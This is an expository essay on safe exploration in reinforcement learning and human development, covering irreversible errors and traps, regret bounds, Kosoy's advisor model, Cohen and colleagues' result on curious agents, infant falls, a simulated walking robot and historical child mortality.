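# Does safe human learning depend on a forgiving world that AI will not share?

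## Learning by trial when some errors are final

Safe exploration is the problem of learning how an unfamiliar world works by acting in it without causing irreparable harm. Computer scientists study it in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. Psychologists and anthropologists see the same problem in infants who put things in their mouths and in communities that have to find out which foods are poisonous. People do much of their learning by trial, and most survive. What protects them matters for artificial intelligence, because that protection may be missing when a machine explores and one mistake could harm everyone.

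Several compatible explanations could account for how people learn safely by trial and error. The world may be forgiving, meaning that most errors a human learner makes are minor, local and recoverable. People may be born cautious. Parents and traditions may steer them away from danger. There are also many people, and they rarely all make the same fatal mistake at once. An engineer can give a machine a teacher or build in some caution, but it is much harder to give it a world in which its errors stay small.

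### The basic terms

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a program. Its environment is whatever it acts on. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes their interaction in steps. At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well things are going. A good agent collects a lot of reward over time, but at first it does not know which actions bring reward.

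So it has to explore, which means taking an action partly to find out what that action does. An article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, gives the example of an unfamiliar red ball that might be leaking a deadly poison or covering a meal. Ignoring the ball makes it hard to find out which.

Every agent starts with a prior, which is what it assumes, or is disposed to do, before it has any experience of its own. A newborn's reflexes are part of its prior. If a programmer decides that a robot should treat unknown objects as fragile, that decision is part of the robot's prior.

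An irreversible error is an action whose harm no later action can undo or make up for. A forager who wastes a morning cannot get it back, but can make up for it by gathering twice as much the next day, so the error is recoverable. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this kind of error with a self-driving car's crash, which the car cannot make up for however well it drives afterwards. Learning theorists call an action or state that causes permanent loss a trap.

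Whether an error is final can depend on who else is around. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot arm that pushes an object off a table. The arm cannot reach the floor, so on its own it is permanently stuck, but a person in the room can put the object back in a few seconds. Similarly, a child who falls into a pond may be trapped if alone but only frightened if an adult is nearby.

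Death is the clearest example of a trap. Cohen and colleagues mention two ways to formalize an agent's destruction: all its future rewards are zero, or its future observations and rewards no longer depend on its actions. Either way, the agent cannot use what it has just learned. Someone who burns a hand on a stove learns something about stoves, but someone who takes a fatal dose learns nothing from it, although a bystander may.

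A reset removes this difficulty by returning a learner to its starting state after a failure, as a video game or a simulator does. A program can steer a simulated car off a cliff ten thousand times and learn from every fall. Much of the mathematics of learning depends on resets or on something equally convenient. Plaut and colleagues write that nearly all of learning theory assumes, openly or tacitly, that a learner can recover from any error. A common version of this assumption is that the agent can get from any state of the environment to any other if it acts suitably. Cohen and colleagues point out that there is no real danger in such an environment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with AI risk, announced work by its research associate Vanessa Kosoy in *New paper* (2019). Kosoy similarly says that most known performance guarantees for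 reinforcement learning either divide learning into separate episodes or assume a world without traps.

### Ten plants, one of them deadly

Suppose a forager finds ten unfamiliar plants in a valley. Nine are edible and one kills anyone who tastes it. The forager knows this but cannot tell which plant is deadly, so each is equally likely to be the one that kills.

Tasting all ten plants is certain to kill the forager, because one of them is poisonous. The forager could taste nine and infer that the tenth is the poison, but would survive only if the poison happened to come last, a 1 in 10 chance. A forager willing to know less could stop after finding three edible plants. This carries a 3 in 10 chance of death, because the forager dies if the poison is among the first three tasted.

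The risk also rises with each success, although in many situations a run of good outcomes is a reason to relax. The first taste is fatal 1 time in 10. If the forager keeps surviving, the second is fatal 1 time in 9, the third 1 time in 8, and the ninth 1 time in 2.

Stopping also has a drawback, because one of the seven untasted plants might be the best food in the valley. Cohen and colleagues describe a similar problem that one of the three faced as a boy, when he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and did not try, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing a great deal.

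A reset would remove the difficulty if the forager's memory survived it. The forager could taste the plants in any order, die at most once, wake at the edge of the valley and live on the other nine. Without that memory, the forager would face the same gamble again with the same odds.

Suppose instead that a hundred foragers enter the valley and taste the plants in turn while the others watch. If one dies, the rest know which plant to avoid. The group loses at most one person and learns about all ten plants, far more than the lone forager could learn at a tolerable risk. For the group, though not for the member who died, a death works rather like a reset with memory intact, because the survivors keep what they learned from it.

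The band's success depends on three conditions. The poison has to act fast enough for the watchers to connect the death with the plant. Plants that look alike must have similar effects, or watching is useless. Most important, the poison must harm only the person who ate it.

An inborn prior also changes the odds, for better or worse depending on how well it matches the dangers in the valley. Suppose three of the ten plants are bitter and the lone forager was born with an aversion to bitter food strong enough to rule them out by smell. If the poisonous plant is one of those three, the forager can safely eat the other seven and gives up only two edible plants. If it is one of the other seven, three tastes carry a 3 in 7 chance of death, or about 43 percent, compared with 30 percent for a forager with no aversion.

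### Kosoy's explanation of why people seem to manage

No theoretical result guarantees that a learner can explore an arbitrary world safely. If one choice leads to lasting good and another to lasting harm, and nothing marks which is which, even a very clever learner can't tell them apart in advance. Cohen and colleagues proved that, under fairly broad assumptions, an agent committed to trying everything ends up destroyed or incapacitated. People also have to act before they know the consequences, in a world that contains traps. Yet most people get through childhood, learn a trade and try many unfamiliar foods without making a fatal mistake.

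Kosoy offered a short explanation of the discrepancy in a forum answer, written soon after Kosoy's posts on learning with an "advisor". The earliest relevant work is Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), in which an agent can let an advisor choose its action at any point. The advisor knows the environment and what counts as reward there, but the agent knows neither.

Kosoy first points to the regularity of the universe. The laws of nature do not change suddenly, and a plant that was edible in spring is usually edible in autumn. A learner whose prior favours simple patterns will therefore often be right about things it has never tried. Kosoy grants that this cannot be the full explanation, because people sometimes have to experiment. In the valley, regularity guarantees that the deadly plant will stay deadly, but this helps only someone who already knows which plant is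 deadly.

Children also learn from their parents, so they do not need to discover alone that a hot stove is dangerous. Adults can draw on much of the knowledge that civilisation has accumulated. Kosoy compares this to the advisor's role, because other people's knowledge limits exploration to options that are already fairly safe. The comparison somewhat overstates what parents know. The advisor in the 2017 post knows the environment completely, whereas a parent knows about the stove and the local plants but not every hazard the child will meet thirty years later.

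Evolution gives infants instincts, such as an expectation that the world consists of objects in three-dimensional space that push on one another. An infant born with this expectation has far fewer possibilities to test than one born with no expectations at all.

Kosoy then raises a difficulty for the appeal to parents and culture. Parents learned about the poisonous plant from their own elders, but somebody first had to learn about it by trial. If humanity is treated as a single agent exploring throughout its history, that agent had no parent to teach it. Citing culture therefore only moves the question from the individual to humanity. Kosoy's answer at that level is that the world seems to have been relatively safe, in the sense that one person could hardly ever do irreparable damage to all of humanity, at least during most of human history. The appeal to instinct has the same problem. Evolution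 also found human instincts by trial and error, and Kosoy suggests that it could keep doing so because it is hard to produce a species that wipes out all life.

If that is right, the other protections also depend on a forgiving world. Tradition and instinct store the results of earlier trials, and those trials could continue because each failure stayed small.

This is a few sentences of informal reasoning rather than a finding, and the evidence for its last step is hard to weigh. Humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence that the world is forgiving than a long safety record is that an airline is safe. People remain to investigate an airline crash, but nobody would be around to record humanity's extinction.

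The answer also does little to explain deliberate thought. People avoid some disasters that nobody has experienced. Governments concluded that a full-scale nuclear war would be a catastrophe without having to fight one. Kosoy has responded to this objection elsewhere by arguing that such foresight draws on knowledge from earlier, safer exploration. For example, a forager who sees a goat die after eating a plant can infer that the plant is dangerous without tasting it. On this view, the question is why learners can so often find out enough about a trap before they reach it. It is far from obvious that they always can, and much depends on whether the next trap resembles anything already known.

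### Individual, group and species

Kosoy's regress changes who counts as the learner. Learning is safe for an individual who is likely to survive their own trials. It is safe for a community that keeps most of its members along with what they have learned. It is safe for the species if humanity survives, even if particular people and communities do not.

The ten plants show how much these can differ. The hundred foragers might arrange their meals in any of three ways. In the first, a cook picks three plants at random and everyone eats the same stew, which kills them all if it contains the deadly plant.

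| How the hundred foragers eat | Average number of deaths | Chance that all hundred die |
|---|---|---|
| Each tastes three random plants alone, and nobody watches | 30 | Practically zero |
| They taste in turn and watch one another | Less than 1 | Zero |
| They share one pot made from three random plants | 30 | 3 in 10 |

Foragers face the same personal risk whether they eat alone or from a shared pot, and the average death toll is the same. But a group whose members eat alone loses about thirty people almost every time and survives, while a group that shares a pot usually loses nobody and sometimes loses everybody. Tasting in turn is by far the best arrangement for the group, though it is still bad for whoever draws the deadly plant.

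Similarly, a species can survive errors that destroy whole groups. If a hundred bands live in a hundred valleys and one band dies from what is in its pot, humanity continues, perhaps without ever hearing what went wrong. The same is true at a larger scale of the long record of evolution, which Kosoy cites as a sign of a safe world. Life has persisted for billions of years, but most of the species that ever lived have died out, so a process that is safe for life as a whole can offer very little protection to any one species.

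Safety for individuals does not guarantee safety for the species either. If an action has a one in a million chance of killing everyone, a person who takes it once runs a smaller risk than many people accept in ordinary life, and could reasonably call it safe. But if a million people each take it once, and their chances are independent, the probability that humanity ends is about 63 percent.

Kosoy's answer therefore depends heavily on its qualification that one person could not do such damage during most of human history. The hundred foragers lose at most one person because the poison harms only the person who swallows it. If it spread from the taster to everyone alive, three tastes would have a 3 in 10 chance of killing everyone, the same chance of death the lone forager faced, and having more people watch would not lower it.

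## What a learner must be given before it can learn safely

The lone forager in the valley lacked information that cleverness could not replace. Learning theorists have proved more generally that no method guarantees safe learning if the learner starts with no relevant knowledge, gets no help and cannot recover from its errors. The proofs use a standard model of acting in an unknown world and a standard measure of performance.

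### Markov decision processes and regret

The model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state, and the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For a forager, the states might be "hungry", "fed" and "dead". Eating an unknown plant when hungry might lead to "fed" with probability 0.9 and to "dead" with probability 0.1. Every action in "dead" leads back to "dead", so that state is a trap. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

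Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, scores a learner by its regret, which is the expected reward of the best policy for the environment minus the expected reward of the agent's own policy. Every learner has some regret, because it has to find out things that a fully informed agent would already know. Theorists consider learning successful if regret grows sublinearly, which means that the average loss per step approaches zero. For example, if regret grows with the square root of time, an agent might lose 10 units in its first 100 steps and 100 units in its first 10,000, so its average loss per step falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and keeps falling. If regret grows linearly, the average loss never approaches zero. Kosoy defines a trap as a state that forces regret to grow at least linearly once the agent has entered it.

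### Heaven or Hell

In a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions and has tried neither. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the agent can observe beforehand distinguishes them.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step in Heaven and 0 in Hell. If it picks the wrong action, it loses one unit at every step after the first, so its regret after T steps is T − 1. Choosing at random does not solve the problem. If the agent goes left with probability p, its expected regret is (1 − p)(T − 1) in a world where left leads to Heaven, and p(T − 1) in a mirror-image world where left leads to Hell. These add up to T − 1, so in at least one of the two worlds the agent can expect to lose half or more of the available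 reward.

If the problem also let the agent stay where it is for a reward of 0.5 per step, a cautious agent might prefer that. An agent that never moved would receive 0.5 less per step than one that went to Heaven, so its regret would also grow linearly.

Experience can't help here, because the only observation that could distinguish the two worlds comes after the choice. A better algorithm or a faster computer would not remove the gamble. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Marcus Hutter gave an almost identical example and concluded that no single system can do well in both worlds.

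### Optimism in the face of uncertainty

Many well-known learning algorithms follow a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty. When the agent is unsure how good an action is, it assumes the best that the evidence allows. Suppose a diner knows that one restaurant deserves 7 out of 10 and has never tried the noodle bar next door. If the diner is an optimist, they assume the noodle bar deserves a 10 and try it. If it is excellent, they have found a better place to eat. If it deserves a 4, they have lost one evening and correct their estimate. The town has a limited number of restaurants, so the diner can lose only a limited number of evenings this way.

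This works because the diner can go somewhere else the next day. Theorists measure how easily an agent can get back on course by the diameter of an MDP, which is the average number of steps the best route takes between the two states that are hardest to connect. *REGAL* (2012) reports that Auer and colleagues found an algorithm whose regret after T steps is, with high probability, at most about D × S × √(A × T), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where D is the diameter, S the number of states and A the number of actions. This bound grows only with the square root of time, so the agent learns successfully. But it also grows in proportion to the diameter, so a diameter a hundred times larger makes the bound a hundred times weaker.

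A world with a trap has no route back from it, so the diameter is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Learning can suffer even without a trap. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) considers learners that do not know whether they can reach every state. When some state is out of reach, no efficient algorithm can keep regret to logarithmic growth, a very slow rate that is possible when the diameter is finite. Theorists still often assume that every state is reachable, as in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025).

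Optimism is dangerous where there are traps, because the less an optimistic agent knows about an action, the more attractive the action looks. Suppose an agent earns 0.9 per step where it is and finds an unmarked door. The door has a 1 percent chance of leading to a reward of 1 per step forever and a 99 percent chance of leading to 0 forever. The expected reward behind the door is 0.01 per step, but an optimist values it at 1 and walks through. The agent then discovers its error but can no longer do anything about it.

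Kosoy has suggested a more selective rule, under which an agent is optimistic about uncertainty it can resolve with little loss and pessimistic about uncertainty it can resolve only with a large loss. To follow this rule, the agent needs some idea of how much it could lose by resolving an uncertainty before it does so.

### Why a guarantee of success can be fatal

Cohen and colleagues proved that even asymptotic optimality, a more modest aim than low regret, leads to disaster. Regret compares the agent with what was possible from the beginning, while asymptotic optimality requires only that the agent eventually does as well as it can from wherever it has ended up. An agent stuck in a trap easily meets this standard, because nothing it could do there would be better.

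Their theorem covers agents that are certain to become optimal in every computable environment, meaning any world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* describes a theoretical agent of this kind called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. The theorem also assumes that, in the agent's actual world, no course of action keeps reward close to the maximum forever. This assumption is called "No Heaven". Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to cause its own destruction, a state Cohen and colleagues call "incapacitated".

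The proof begins by showing that the agent has to try everything. Suppose it eats a certain kind of mushroom seven times and then never again, although it keeps finding more. A second world could be identical until the agent eats an eighth mushroom, and then give it maximum reward forever. Everything the agent has seen fits both worlds. An agent that is certain to become optimal in every computable world has to do well in the second one too, so it cannot pass up the eighth mushroom forever. The same reasoning applies to every later mushroom, and to any other course of action that a program could describe. The No Heaven assumption matters because an agent that already earned nearly the maximum would lose almost nothing by ignoring the mushroom.

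If an action has a 1 in 100 chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1 percent. Because the agent never stops trying, that chance falls to zero in the long run unless the opportunities for destruction stop recurring.

The term "incapacitated" is disputable. Cohen and colleagues argue that any advanced agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, can destroy itself, and that losing this ability would mean losing much else. They grant that the word does not suit a chess program. A child in a well-padded nursery cannot do itself fatal harm either, and nobody would call that a disaster. The theorem sets no timescale, so an agent might flourish for a million years before it is destroyed or incapacitated.

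An agent can avoid this outcome by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues give an example that amounts to a choice between two levers. A steady lever always gives a reward of 0.5. An uncertain lever gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent believes there is an even chance that it will never give a reward. The agent discounts rewards by 10 percent for each step of delay. At the start, trying the uncertain lever once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so it is worth exploring. If the agent tries that lever at step 100 and gets nothing, it concludes that the chance the lever will never give a reward is 102 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent always chooses the steady lever from then on. This avoids the risk of further exploration, but the agent will miss the higher reward if the uncertain lever starts giving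 it later, say at step 5,000.

In a forum post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen concluded that exploration is not safe, so a person or another trusted party should do it for the agent. That protects the agent, but the trusted party still has to learn about the dangers somehow.

### Learnable and unlearnable priors

The agent with two levers relied on its prior to decide when to stop. Kosoy considers how well an agent can do on average across the worlds its prior allows, which is a less demanding test than the worst case. A prior is learnable if some algorithm's average regret per step shrinks towards zero as the agent cares about an ever longer future. Kosoy says that priors containing traps are, in general, unlearnable. In Heaven or Hell, for example, an agent that gives even odds to the two mirror-image worlds loses half of the available reward on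 average, however far ahead it looks.

Some priors with traps are still learnable, because the agent can find out where the traps are without entering them. Suppose the two actions are opening two doors, and each door has a window. Looking through a window takes one step. The agent then chooses correctly, and its regret never exceeds about 1.

Now suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that someone has painted over the windows. In that case the agent has to guess, and is wrong half the time. Its average loss settles at 0.5 percent of the available reward and never reaches zero, so this prior is unlearnable in Kosoy's sense. The agent still does nearly as well as one that could always see through the glass.

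Checking in advance whether a prior is learnable would be useful, but Kosoy states, without giving a proof, that this is NP-hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. One example is deciding whether some selection from a list of numbers adds up to exactly a given total. Trying every selection takes about a billion sums for a list of 30 numbers and about a trillion for 40. No known method stays fast for every long list. Computer scientists suspect that none exists, but The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described the question as unsolved in late November.

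According to Kosoy, finding the best policy for a prior with traps is also NP-hard. NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, so particular priors may be easy to check. But probably no single efficient procedure can sort all priors into learnable and unlearnable.

### Three ways out

A learner therefore needs something it cannot get from its own reasoning. Plaut and colleagues group the assumptions researchers have used into three types: all errors are recoverable, the learner has prior knowledge, or the learner has outside help. These correspond roughly to a forgiving world, evolved priors and cultural transmission.

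The most common assumption is that the learner can recover from its mistakes. Researchers can use resets or worlds without traps, or they can build the assumption into the scoring. Some definitions of regret compare the agent with a better policy only from the agent's present position. Under these definitions, an agent that has entered Hell counts as a success, because every action there is equally bad.

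These theorems require every error to be recoverable, which only loosely matches the forgiving world people live in, where a fall from a cliff or a poisonous plant can still kill. The standard model also has only one learner, so it does not exactly represent the hundred foragers who watched one another.

Other researchers allow traps but give the learner enough prior knowledge to avoid them. In some models, the learner knows exactly which actions cause catastrophe. In others, it starts with one completely safe policy and gets periodic resets. An evolved prior, such as the forager's aversion to bitter food, is much cruder. Natural selection produced that aversion through the deaths of animals that lacked it, whereas an engineer who gives a robot a list of forbidden actions already knows which actions are dangerous.

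In the model that Plaut and colleagues use, outside help comes from a mentor, who shows what it would do in the current situation whenever the learner asks. They measure regret against the mentor, so the learner's guarantee is only as good as the mentor's performance. Kosoy requires more of the mentor, called an advisor, which must never enter a trap and must always have some minimum chance of choosing the best action. Under these conditions, the learner can approach the performance of the best policy even if the advisor usually does worse.

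Parents and traditions do not meet these conditions reliably, because they know only some of the hazards. But a parent will pull a toddler away from the stove without being asked, whereas a learner with a mentor has to recognise that it is in an unfamiliar situation and ask for help.

### Worst cases and a regular world

Many of these theorems cover every world that the mathematics allows, including absurd ones, such as a world where eating an eighth mushroom brings paradise, a possibility any sensible forager would ignore. The real world is regular, as Kosoy pointed out, and a minor harm often gives warning of a greater one. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this kind of warning, and give the example of someone who survives serious food poisoning and is more careful about food afterwards.

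The objection is right about the size of the danger, since an impossibility theorem does not show that unmarked traps are common. If they are as rare as the painted-over windows, a learner can do very well without meeting the theoretical standard.

But a learner benefits from regularity only if it already expects the right kind. Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to an agent that cannot rule out any computable world in advance. A person immediately dismisses the idea that the eighth mushroom is magical. The agent cannot learn to do so from experience, because the first seven would look ordinary whether or not the eighth was magical. It needs a prior that already counts against that possibility.

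Plaut and colleagues assume a kind of regularity called local generalization. If the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one, and the difference in risk is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two situations. For example, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. Without this assumption, even a learner with a mentor cannot be sure of avoiding catastrophe, because advice about one case might be useless in the next. But local generalization is not enough by itself, because it extends knowledge from one case to others, and an agent facing Heaven or Hell has no first case to start from.

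A general preference for simple explanations is not enough either. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable world, gives more weight to simpler ones and picks the action with the highest expected reward. What counts as simple depends on the programming language used to describe the worlds. Leike and Hutter showed that a perverse choice of language can make AIXI follow almost any routine. With such a language, AIXI gives great weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent keeps to the routine but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates.

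In one version of the construction, the agent gives a probability of about 91 percent to a world that punishes any deviation from its routine. It therefore values deviating at no more than about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and keeps to the routine as long as it expects more than 0.1 from it. It never discovers that the punishment is imaginary, because it would have to deviate to find out. Leike's later thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the point to any agent of this type whose possible worlds include errors it cannot recover from, provided someone is free to choose the probabilities it initially gives those worlds.

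These priors are contrived, and a more natural prior might avoid the problem, but Leike and Hutter knew of no agreed way to decide which prior is natural. A regular world therefore makes safe learning possible only for a learner whose expectations happen to fit it. How closely they must fit depends on how common unmarked traps are and how much damage each one does, which vary from world to world and can't be derived from a theorem.

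## How the world limits the cost of one learner's errors

In an online discussion of Kosoy's research agenda, Kosoy and a critic tried to work out which regularities of the real world let people avoid most of its traps. One of Kosoy's proposals, which was purely mathematical, starts with a neutral prior and lowers the weight of each possible world according to the agent's regret there. It multiplies each weight by e^(−β × regret), where β sets the strength of the optimism. Suppose two worlds start out equally likely, and the agent would lose a tenth of the available reward in one and nine tenths in the other. With β at 5, the milder world ends up with about 98 percent of the weight. Kosoy's full version is harder to compute because the weights and the agent's behaviour depend on each other.

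The critic objected that such an agent would expect the world to be safe for no reason. It would doubt that a mushroom was poisonous just because poison would harm it badly. The critic listed several better grounds that people have for confidence, mostly facts of physics, as a start towards a theory of why so many traps are avoidable.

### Why most effects stay small

The critic's list begins with the regularity of physical laws, which Kosoy also relied on. A child who drops a glass in the kitchen and sees it break knows that a glass dropped in the bathroom, or next week, would break too. Conditions can still change while the laws stay the same. Ice that held a skater on Monday may break on Thursday because the weather has warmed.

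Physical effects also spread from each place to the places next to it, so distance and barriers give protection. A burning pan can ruin a kitchen, but it cannot set fire to a house across the valley unless something burns in between.

Most effects then fade. A stone thrown into a pond makes ripples that soon become too small to see, and their energy warms the water very slightly. The critic counted even the butterfly whose wingbeat changes the weather weeks later as support for this view. Nobody can predict which way the wingbeat will push the weather, and it is about as likely to prevent a storm as to cause one, so for anyone deciding what to do, it is just noise. Some larger disturbances fade only partly. Long after an earthquake, the effects that matter are mostly aggregate ones, such as the total work the region lost and the total harm to people's health.

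Small systems often behave like large ones, so a learner can make mistakes on a small one first. A cook tastes a spoonful of soup before serving the pot. Children who dam a stream with mud learn that water breaks through at the weakest point, as it does in a river. The critic's own example was a city, which works in many ways like a nation.

Learners also have people around them who want them to survive. An adult will often stop a toddler who is heading for a road.

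Several of these features limit how far harm spreads without making it milder for the person who made the error. A fall from a cliff follows uniform laws, and its physical effects are local and soon fade, but it still kills the climber. The band of foragers watching one another taste plants can keep learning as long as a poisonous plant harms only the taster. A lone learner also needs the harm from their own errors to be small. Psychologists have measured this harm most closely in infants learning to walk.

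### Why infants fall softly

*Walking and falling* (Ossmy, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that walking infants fall about 17 times an hour during free play. Two members of the team had earlier filmed 138 infants, aged 13 to 19 months, in a laboratory playroom and recorded 563 falls. The infants fussed after 4 percent of the falls, and caregivers showed concern after 8 percent. The infants usually resumed playing within seconds. They moved roughly as much after a fall as before it, and did not avoid the objects or places involved.

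Simple mechanics explains much of this. The energy of a fall from standing is roughly the body's mass times the strength of gravity times the distance its centre of mass drops. That is about 39 joules for a 10-kilogram toddler whose centre of mass drops 40 centimetres, and about 690 joules, between 17 and 18 times as much, for a 70-kilogram adult whose centre of mass drops one metre. The masses and distances are round numbers, but the ratio is close to the estimate by Ossmy and colleagues that an infant's fall has one-eighteenth of the energy it would have if the infant had an adult's size and walking speed.

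The difference is so large because a smaller body has less mass and also falls a shorter distance. A body half as tall with the same proportions has one eighth of the mass and falls half as far, so it lands with one sixteenth of the energy.

Infants also fall in ways that limit injury. They take quick steps to regain balance, grab furniture, bend their knees and put out their hands. They mostly land on their hands, legs or buttocks, and the head seldom hits the floor. Fat and muscle absorb part of the impact, and an infant's bones bend more easily than an adult's.

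Serious falls happen. The researchers describe a "pyramid of pain", with harmless falls at its base. About 30 percent of infants have a fall their caregivers still remember months later, 3 percent have one that needs medical attention, and about 3 in a million die from a fall. These are shares of infants, so the risk from a single fall is far lower. If an infant plays actively for six hours a day, 17 falls an hour make about 10,000 falls in 100 days. If 3 percent of infants need a doctor in that time, roughly one fall in 340,000 leads to medical care. The real number depends on how long infants play and for how many months the injuries were counted, but an ordinary fall is extremely safe under any reasonable assumptions.

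In the films, mistakes in walking do these infants almost no harm. This is partly because they practise in a playroom with an adult present, and the films do not show how they would fare alone on rocky ground.

### A robot that paid nothing for falling

Errors with mild consequences might still be bad for learning, because an infant could learn faster from a painful fall that clearly marks the mistake. Nobody can raise the same infant twice with different penalties for falling, so Ossmy and colleagues used a simulated robot instead.

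The robot was 57 centimetres tall, weighed 4.5 kilograms and could already walk, though very slowly. A program adjusted 24 settings of its gait, such as its step size and how high it lifted its feet. The robot earned reward for covering distance towards a series of targets, with a bonus for arriving early. It lost reward for overshooting when it was supposed to stop. The targets came from the recorded paths of 75 infants, aged 15 months, playing in a large room. The researchers sorted the infants into five groups by walking style and built a one-hour training path from each group.

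They then varied the penalty for falling, comparing the 5 points used as standard in earlier work with this robot with 0, 2.5, 10 and 500 points. After training, they tested the robot either on the path it knew or on one of the other four. They ran each of the 125 combinations of training path, penalty and test path 100 times, for 12,500 runs in all.

The robot walked farthest and improved most when falls in training carried no penalty, even though the measure of improvement subtracted the standard 5 points for each fall during the test. It did worst with the penalty of 500. Both results held on familiar and new paths, and in most comparisons a lower penalty helped more on the new paths.

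A high penalty for falling can make a walking program too cautious. If a fast gait earns 100 points for distance but leads to three falls, and a slow gait earns 60 points with no falls, then a penalty of 5 points per fall leaves the fast gait with the higher score, 85 to 60. With a penalty of 500, the fast gait scores minus 1,400, and the program adopts the slow one. It then stops practicing the fast gait, even if a little more practice would have eliminated the falls.

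Ossmy and colleagues suggest that a low penalty for falling helps infants by keeping them keen to practise. The robot experiment cannot confirm this, because the robot has no enthusiasm and trained on the same paths whatever the penalty. The results support the narrower claim that a learner can search better for a good way to walk when it does not avoid every movement that might end in a fall.

Even with "zero penalty", a robot that fell earned less reward, because it was not moving towards its target while on the ground and so arrived later. It therefore still had a reason to stay upright.

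The study is much less informative about safety. Every run began with an undamaged robot, so no fall could leave it damaged for the next run. The penalty was only a number in the score, and setting it to zero made falls count for less but did not make the floor softer. Every fall within a condition also carried the same penalty, whereas real falls range from a bump on the carpet to a drop from a balcony.

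Suppose that one fall in 10,000 broke a real robot beyond repair. A robot that fell 100 times a day would have a 37 percent chance of lasting 100 days. A simulated robot trained with no penalty for falling would have learned nothing about this danger, and a short real-world trial would probably miss it too. The experiment shows that treating errors as minor helps when they are minor, but it doesn't test whether they are, because the designers of the simulation had already made them so.

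Infants can learn from falls in some circumstances. In an experiment that Ossmy and colleagues cite, infants repeatedly fell into a soft, clearly marked foam pit. They began to touch the foam before stepping, waited longer, and either avoided the pit or found another way to cross. They could learn this because the pit did not hurt them the first time. Most everyday falls happen because infants' legs give way or they trip over their own feet, so these falls offer no such lesson about a place. If infants avoided every place where they fell, they would soon have nowhere left to walk.

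### Most children who died early did not die of exploring

Until recently, childhood was very dangerous. In *Infant and child death in the human environment of evolutionary adaptation*, Volk and Atkinson (2013) gathered records from 20 hunter-gatherer populations and 43 historical ones. On average, about 27 percent of infants died in their first year and about 47.5 percent of children died before puberty. About 28 percent of those who reached their first birthday therefore died before puberty.

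These deaths do not mean that adults died young. Gurven and Kaplan (2007), in *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers*, argue that modern humans have an adaptive life span of 68 to 78 years, based on mortality in small-scale societies around the world. Yet among the traditional hunter-gatherers they studied, about two in five children died before the age of 15.

How this compares with other apes is less clear. Volk and Atkinson conclude that human children died at higher rates than young orangutans or bonobos, and possibly at higher rates than young chimpanzees and gorillas. But in the figures Gurven and Kaplan compared, young chimpanzees die at higher rates than human children. Only about a third of chimpanzees reach age 15 in the wild, compared with nearly two thirds in captivity. Different surroundings can therefore nearly double the share of young that survive, without any change in the species'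 inborn caution. But zoos provide food and veterinary care and keep out predators, so we cannot tell from the comparison how many wild deaths resulted from the young animals' own mistakes.

The cause of death matters more here than the total number of deaths, because an infant who dies of malaria has not died from trying something. A child who drowns while finding out how deep a river is has made an irreversible error of exploration.

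A study of the Hiwi, a people of the Venezuelan plains who lived by hunting and gathering until the late twentieth century, shows how hard it is to separate the two. In *High adult mortality among Hiwi hunter-gatherers*, Hill, Hurtado and Walker (2007) recorded the histories of 779 people, 427 of whom had died by 1992, and sorted the deaths into disease, congenital and degenerative problems, accidents, and violence. Before the Hiwi made peaceful contact with other Venezuelans in 1960, 30 of the 152 infants in the study's life tables (about 20 percent) died in their first year. After contact, 54 of 190 (about 28 percent) did. Infants are unlikely to have begun exploring more boldly, but Hill and colleagues note that the Hiwi were more exposed to infectious disease after contact. Parents also killed some newborns, more often girls, which is the main reason more girls than boys died in infancy.

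Children's own errors matter more between the ages of one and nine, and exploration killed some Hiwi children. Hill and colleagues attribute deaths at these ages mainly to disease and the environment, to which children become less vulnerable as their bodies grow. But they add that the accident rate is high because children lack experience.

Even a full count of accidents would not show how many children die from their own experiments. The study's accident category includes drowning, burns, choking and getting lost, which can all result from a child's experiment, but it also includes people who died while sleeping or in someone else's hunting accident. The disease category, meanwhile, includes some deaths that did result from experiments, such as when a child tries drinking from a dirty pool and dies of diarrhoea. Accident counts also depend on care, because fewer children drown in a river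 when adults keep them away from it. *Demography and Childcare in Preindustrial Societies* (Hewlett, 1991) used data from 57 societies to examine how causes of death and other population statistics relate to childcare.

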